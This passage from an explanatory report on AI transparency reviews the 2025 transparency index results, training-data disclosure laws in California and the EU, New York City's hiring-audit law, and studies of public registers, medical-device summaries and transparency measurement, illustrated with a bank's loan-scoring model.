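Most of the 17-point drop in the average score came from replacing five fairly open companies with four secretive ones: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average. Among these nine, Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while IBM's rose by 31 and Writer's by 16. Excluding Mistral, the average fall was about 2 points.

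Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and 9 were unchanged. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a broad description of its model's capabilities, but it now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. Others became easier, because a company need only name its five largest sources of a given kind of data, or can earn a point by saying which other firm holds the information. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect of these changes, so even the 6-point fall may not reflect a real loss of openness.

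Some of the loss came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's case is more mixed. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the index also switched from an open-weight Mistral model to a closed one.

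The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. This lowers the scores and leaves the public with less information, because companies that wrote reports in 2024 disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it can't show what they disclose about their current models, or whether the laws that have since taken effect have changed what they disclose.

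### Training-data summaries in California and Europe

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI for public use in the state to post a summary of their training data, including the data's sources and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law wouldn't apply to the loan model, which only produces a score.

The bill originally required "a description" of the data. After industry objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

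*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the early responses in January, by which time OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted disclosures. OpenAI's short document lists its sources as public data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and staff. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, which says the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

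xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. It also complained that the law never explains how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues, who favour transparency, think this criticism has some force.

The EU's equivalent duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers must fill in a template from the AI Office. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for these summaries using search engines, AI tools, model pages and company websites. By 20 January 2026 they had found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure that Microsoft didn't present as one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

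The five documents were scored on up to 242 criteria, with important ones given more weight. For example, one criterion was whether the provider gave its name, and another was whether it gave a way to contact it. "Transparency" here covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Published by | Transparency | Usefulness |
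|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft responded to the template's questions about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Even a company with a high grade may not have disclosed much. Bria says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

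Small and open developers had therefore complied before the largest companies. Providers have longer to publish summaries for older models, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that many major providers had released updated models since August 2025. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Enforcement became possible only in August 2026, so the January count may be out of date.

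OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had met a vague Californian duty within weeks but not a detailed European one after five months. The difference is more likely due to what each duty requires than to fear of penalties, because neither law had much enforcement behind it in January. A few general paragraphs take little effort to write and reveal little, while a completed template gives competitors and copyright lawyers details they could use.

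### Hiring tools, public registers and medical devices

Once a system is in use, the duty to inform often falls on many separate deployers, and compliance becomes harder to measure. Since July 2023, for example, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

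In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). These figures are not compliance rates, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. An employer with no audit report on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law, and a job applicant can't tell which.

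A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that New York City was missing violations. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and people who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

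The bank could use the same weakness to avoid publishing anything. If a transparency duty applies only when a model largely determines the decision, the bank can say that its loan officers decide. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids part of this problem because it has no such condition.

Government registers have a similar gap. The United Kingdom made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. Without an independent list of the tools departments use, outsiders can't calculate what share is missing.

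Medical devices are easier to study because regulators publish lists of the products they have cleared. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of 1,012 devices and scored them on 17 kinds of information. The average score was 3.3, and nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study. In Europe, *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documents on 14 radiology products. The median was 29% of the possible points, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%.

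These results describe what doctors and patients can read. The FDA may have seen far more in a manufacturer's confidential application, so a thin public summary doesn't prove that the agency knew too little when it cleared a device. But hospitals can't see those applications when choosing between products.

The duties to disclose chatbots and mark synthetic content under Article 50 of the AI Act have applied for only four months, so it is too early for comparable figures. Regulators should find the marking duty easier to check than most, since they can generate a hundred images and count how many carry a mark. They would learn less from this about whether people feel better informed. When Smith and colleagues asked what transparency should achieve, about a third of policymakers chose knowing that AI was involved, compared with 13% to 15% of users and builders. Smith and colleagues would prefer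 to call such laws "disclosure" laws, so that nobody thinks the wider problem is solved.

### Little evidence on monitoring

There is very little evidence on whether companies keep useful logs, check for drift, or hear about failures from the organisations that use their systems. The AI Act's monitoring duty has not yet taken effect, so auditors have nothing to check under it. Once it does, companies will hold most of the records internally.

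On average, companies met 43% of the transparency index's seven indicators on monitoring after release, which include whether a company reports security incidents and has a way for outsiders to report flaws. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. But a company can meet these indicators by describing its procedures, so the scores don't show how many reports it receives or what it does about them.

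IBM and Writer, two of the highest scorers, said they lacked key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Under the index's rules, a company can earn a point for admitting that it lacks information if it names who has it. That is fair to the company, but it means a developer can earn the point without knowing how people use its model. The builders in Mozilla's survey had a similar problem.

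If the supplier of the loan model were in this position, it could publish an excellent monitoring policy and still never learn that self-employed borrowers were repaying more often than the scores predicted, because the bank would have the repayment records and its contract might not require it to share them. To check the monitoring, an auditor would need to follow one problem from start to finish, for example by picking a complaint made to the bank and asking the supplier to show when it received the complaint and what it changed in response.

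### The tools for measuring transparency

Weak measurement is part of the reason for the thin evidence. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 studies, published between January 2019 and July 2025, that proposed or used a way of evaluating transparency. They sorted the studies by their main method:

| Main method | Studies |
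|---|---|
| Checklist | 9 |
| Expert judgement or narrative analysis | 5 |
| Output of explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME | 4 |
| Survey of people's perceptions | 4 |
| Composite index | 3 |
| Weighted score | 2 |
| Rating scale | 1 |

Checklists are popular because almost any organisation can use them, but they seldom measure quality. A supplier that has written two sentences about its training data can tick the same box for documenting it as one that has written forty pages. One of the more promising alternatives in the review scores how much documentation exists, how recent it is and whether it is accurate, although it still depends on a reviewer's judgement.

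Nineteen of the 28 studies referred to a legal or ethical framework such as the AI Act, but only four explicitly linked their measures to specific obligations. The supplier could so score well on most of these tools without knowing whether it had complied with Article 13. Linking measures to obligations takes legal and technical work, and Karanxha and Ofem note that the studies that did this needed a large initial investment. The delay in European standards probably makes it harder.

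Only six studies involved stakeholders, usually just once, and these were often experts rather than the people affected. Most methods assess a system at a single point in time. Where studies mentioned continuous monitoring, it was generally an idea rather than a working process. Nine studies concerned health care, where record-keeping is already well established. Finance was among the under-represented sectors, so banks would find few methods designed for them.

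The review is limited because it left out reports from companies and governments, which may use better methods in practice, and because the reviewers stopped each search after ten irrelevant results in a row.

### Why a compliant disclosure can leave people uninformed

Even if every company published every required document, many readers would learn little they could use. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that can cause this: a law may require information that can't achieve the law's stated purpose, there may be no check on whether the information is true, or publishing it may change nothing.

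Copyright is an example of the first gap. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book cannot find out from a statement that the data "may include" copyrighted works. She needs to be able to submit her text and get a yes or no, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. AB 2013 requires only a description of the datasets, so a company can comply without answering her question. Other purposes require more access. Someone studying bias, for example, might have to examine samples of the data or all of it.

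Statements about training data are difficult to check because outsiders can infer little about a model's training from the finished model. It may have memorised a passage that it never repeats, and it can sometimes produce a passage that wasn't in its data by combining fragments. Outsiders also can't tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to false statements may have to come from people with inside knowledge, such as data workers and vendors.

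A loosely worded duty could allow the same gaps in the loan model supplier's disclosures. The supplier could truthfully say, "We trained the model on several years of consumer loan records from multiple sources," without telling the bank whether those records include self-employed borrowers. The bank can't find that out from the model alone. If the bank has already signed a five-year contract, even a frank answer may come too late to help.

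The third gap depends partly on the reader. Smith and colleagues asked users, builders and policymakers about 13 transparency features of generative AI tools, including source citations, privacy information and independent audits. They put importance and availability on scales from 0 to 100:

| Group | Average importance | Average share who said a feature was available |
|---|---|---|
| End-users | 82 | 47% |
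| Policymakers | 83 | 60% |
| Builders | 84 | 65% |

Builders and users cared about the features almost equally, but users were much less likely to think their tools had them. Since the question was about a tool each person had used, the two groups may have been thinking of different products. Builders probably also know where to look. Companies usually put privacy information in policies and settings menus, and 80% of builders said it was available, compared with 66% of users.

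The availability figures leave out everyone who answered "I don't know". Of the 400 people surveyed, 121 gave that answer about independent audits and 112 about information on training data. A company that posts an audit on a compliance page has met a duty to publish, but the audit is no use to people who don't know it is there.

Users most lacked an indication of how confident the system was in its answer. The gap between its importance and its availability was 55 points among users and about 30 among builders and policymakers. None of the training-data laws would give users this information. Users' needs also changed with the situation. When they imagined a low-stakes question, 12% put the system's limits among the three most useful things to know, compared with 44% when the question was about their health.

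Publishing more information does not always help. One study in Karanxha and Ofem's review found that people became more anxious when they received information without enough context. But Smith and colleagues caution against cutting back on technical documents just because the public doesn't read them. Builders and policymakers do use them, and companies can present the same facts more plainly for everyone else.

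A regulator could test a disclosure on its intended readers, much as the bank could test its refusal letter. For example, it could have the bank's analysts read the supplier's note and then ask them whether the model is suitable for self-employed applicants. If most of them couldn't answer, the supplier would have to rewrite the note, even if it covered every item on the checklist.
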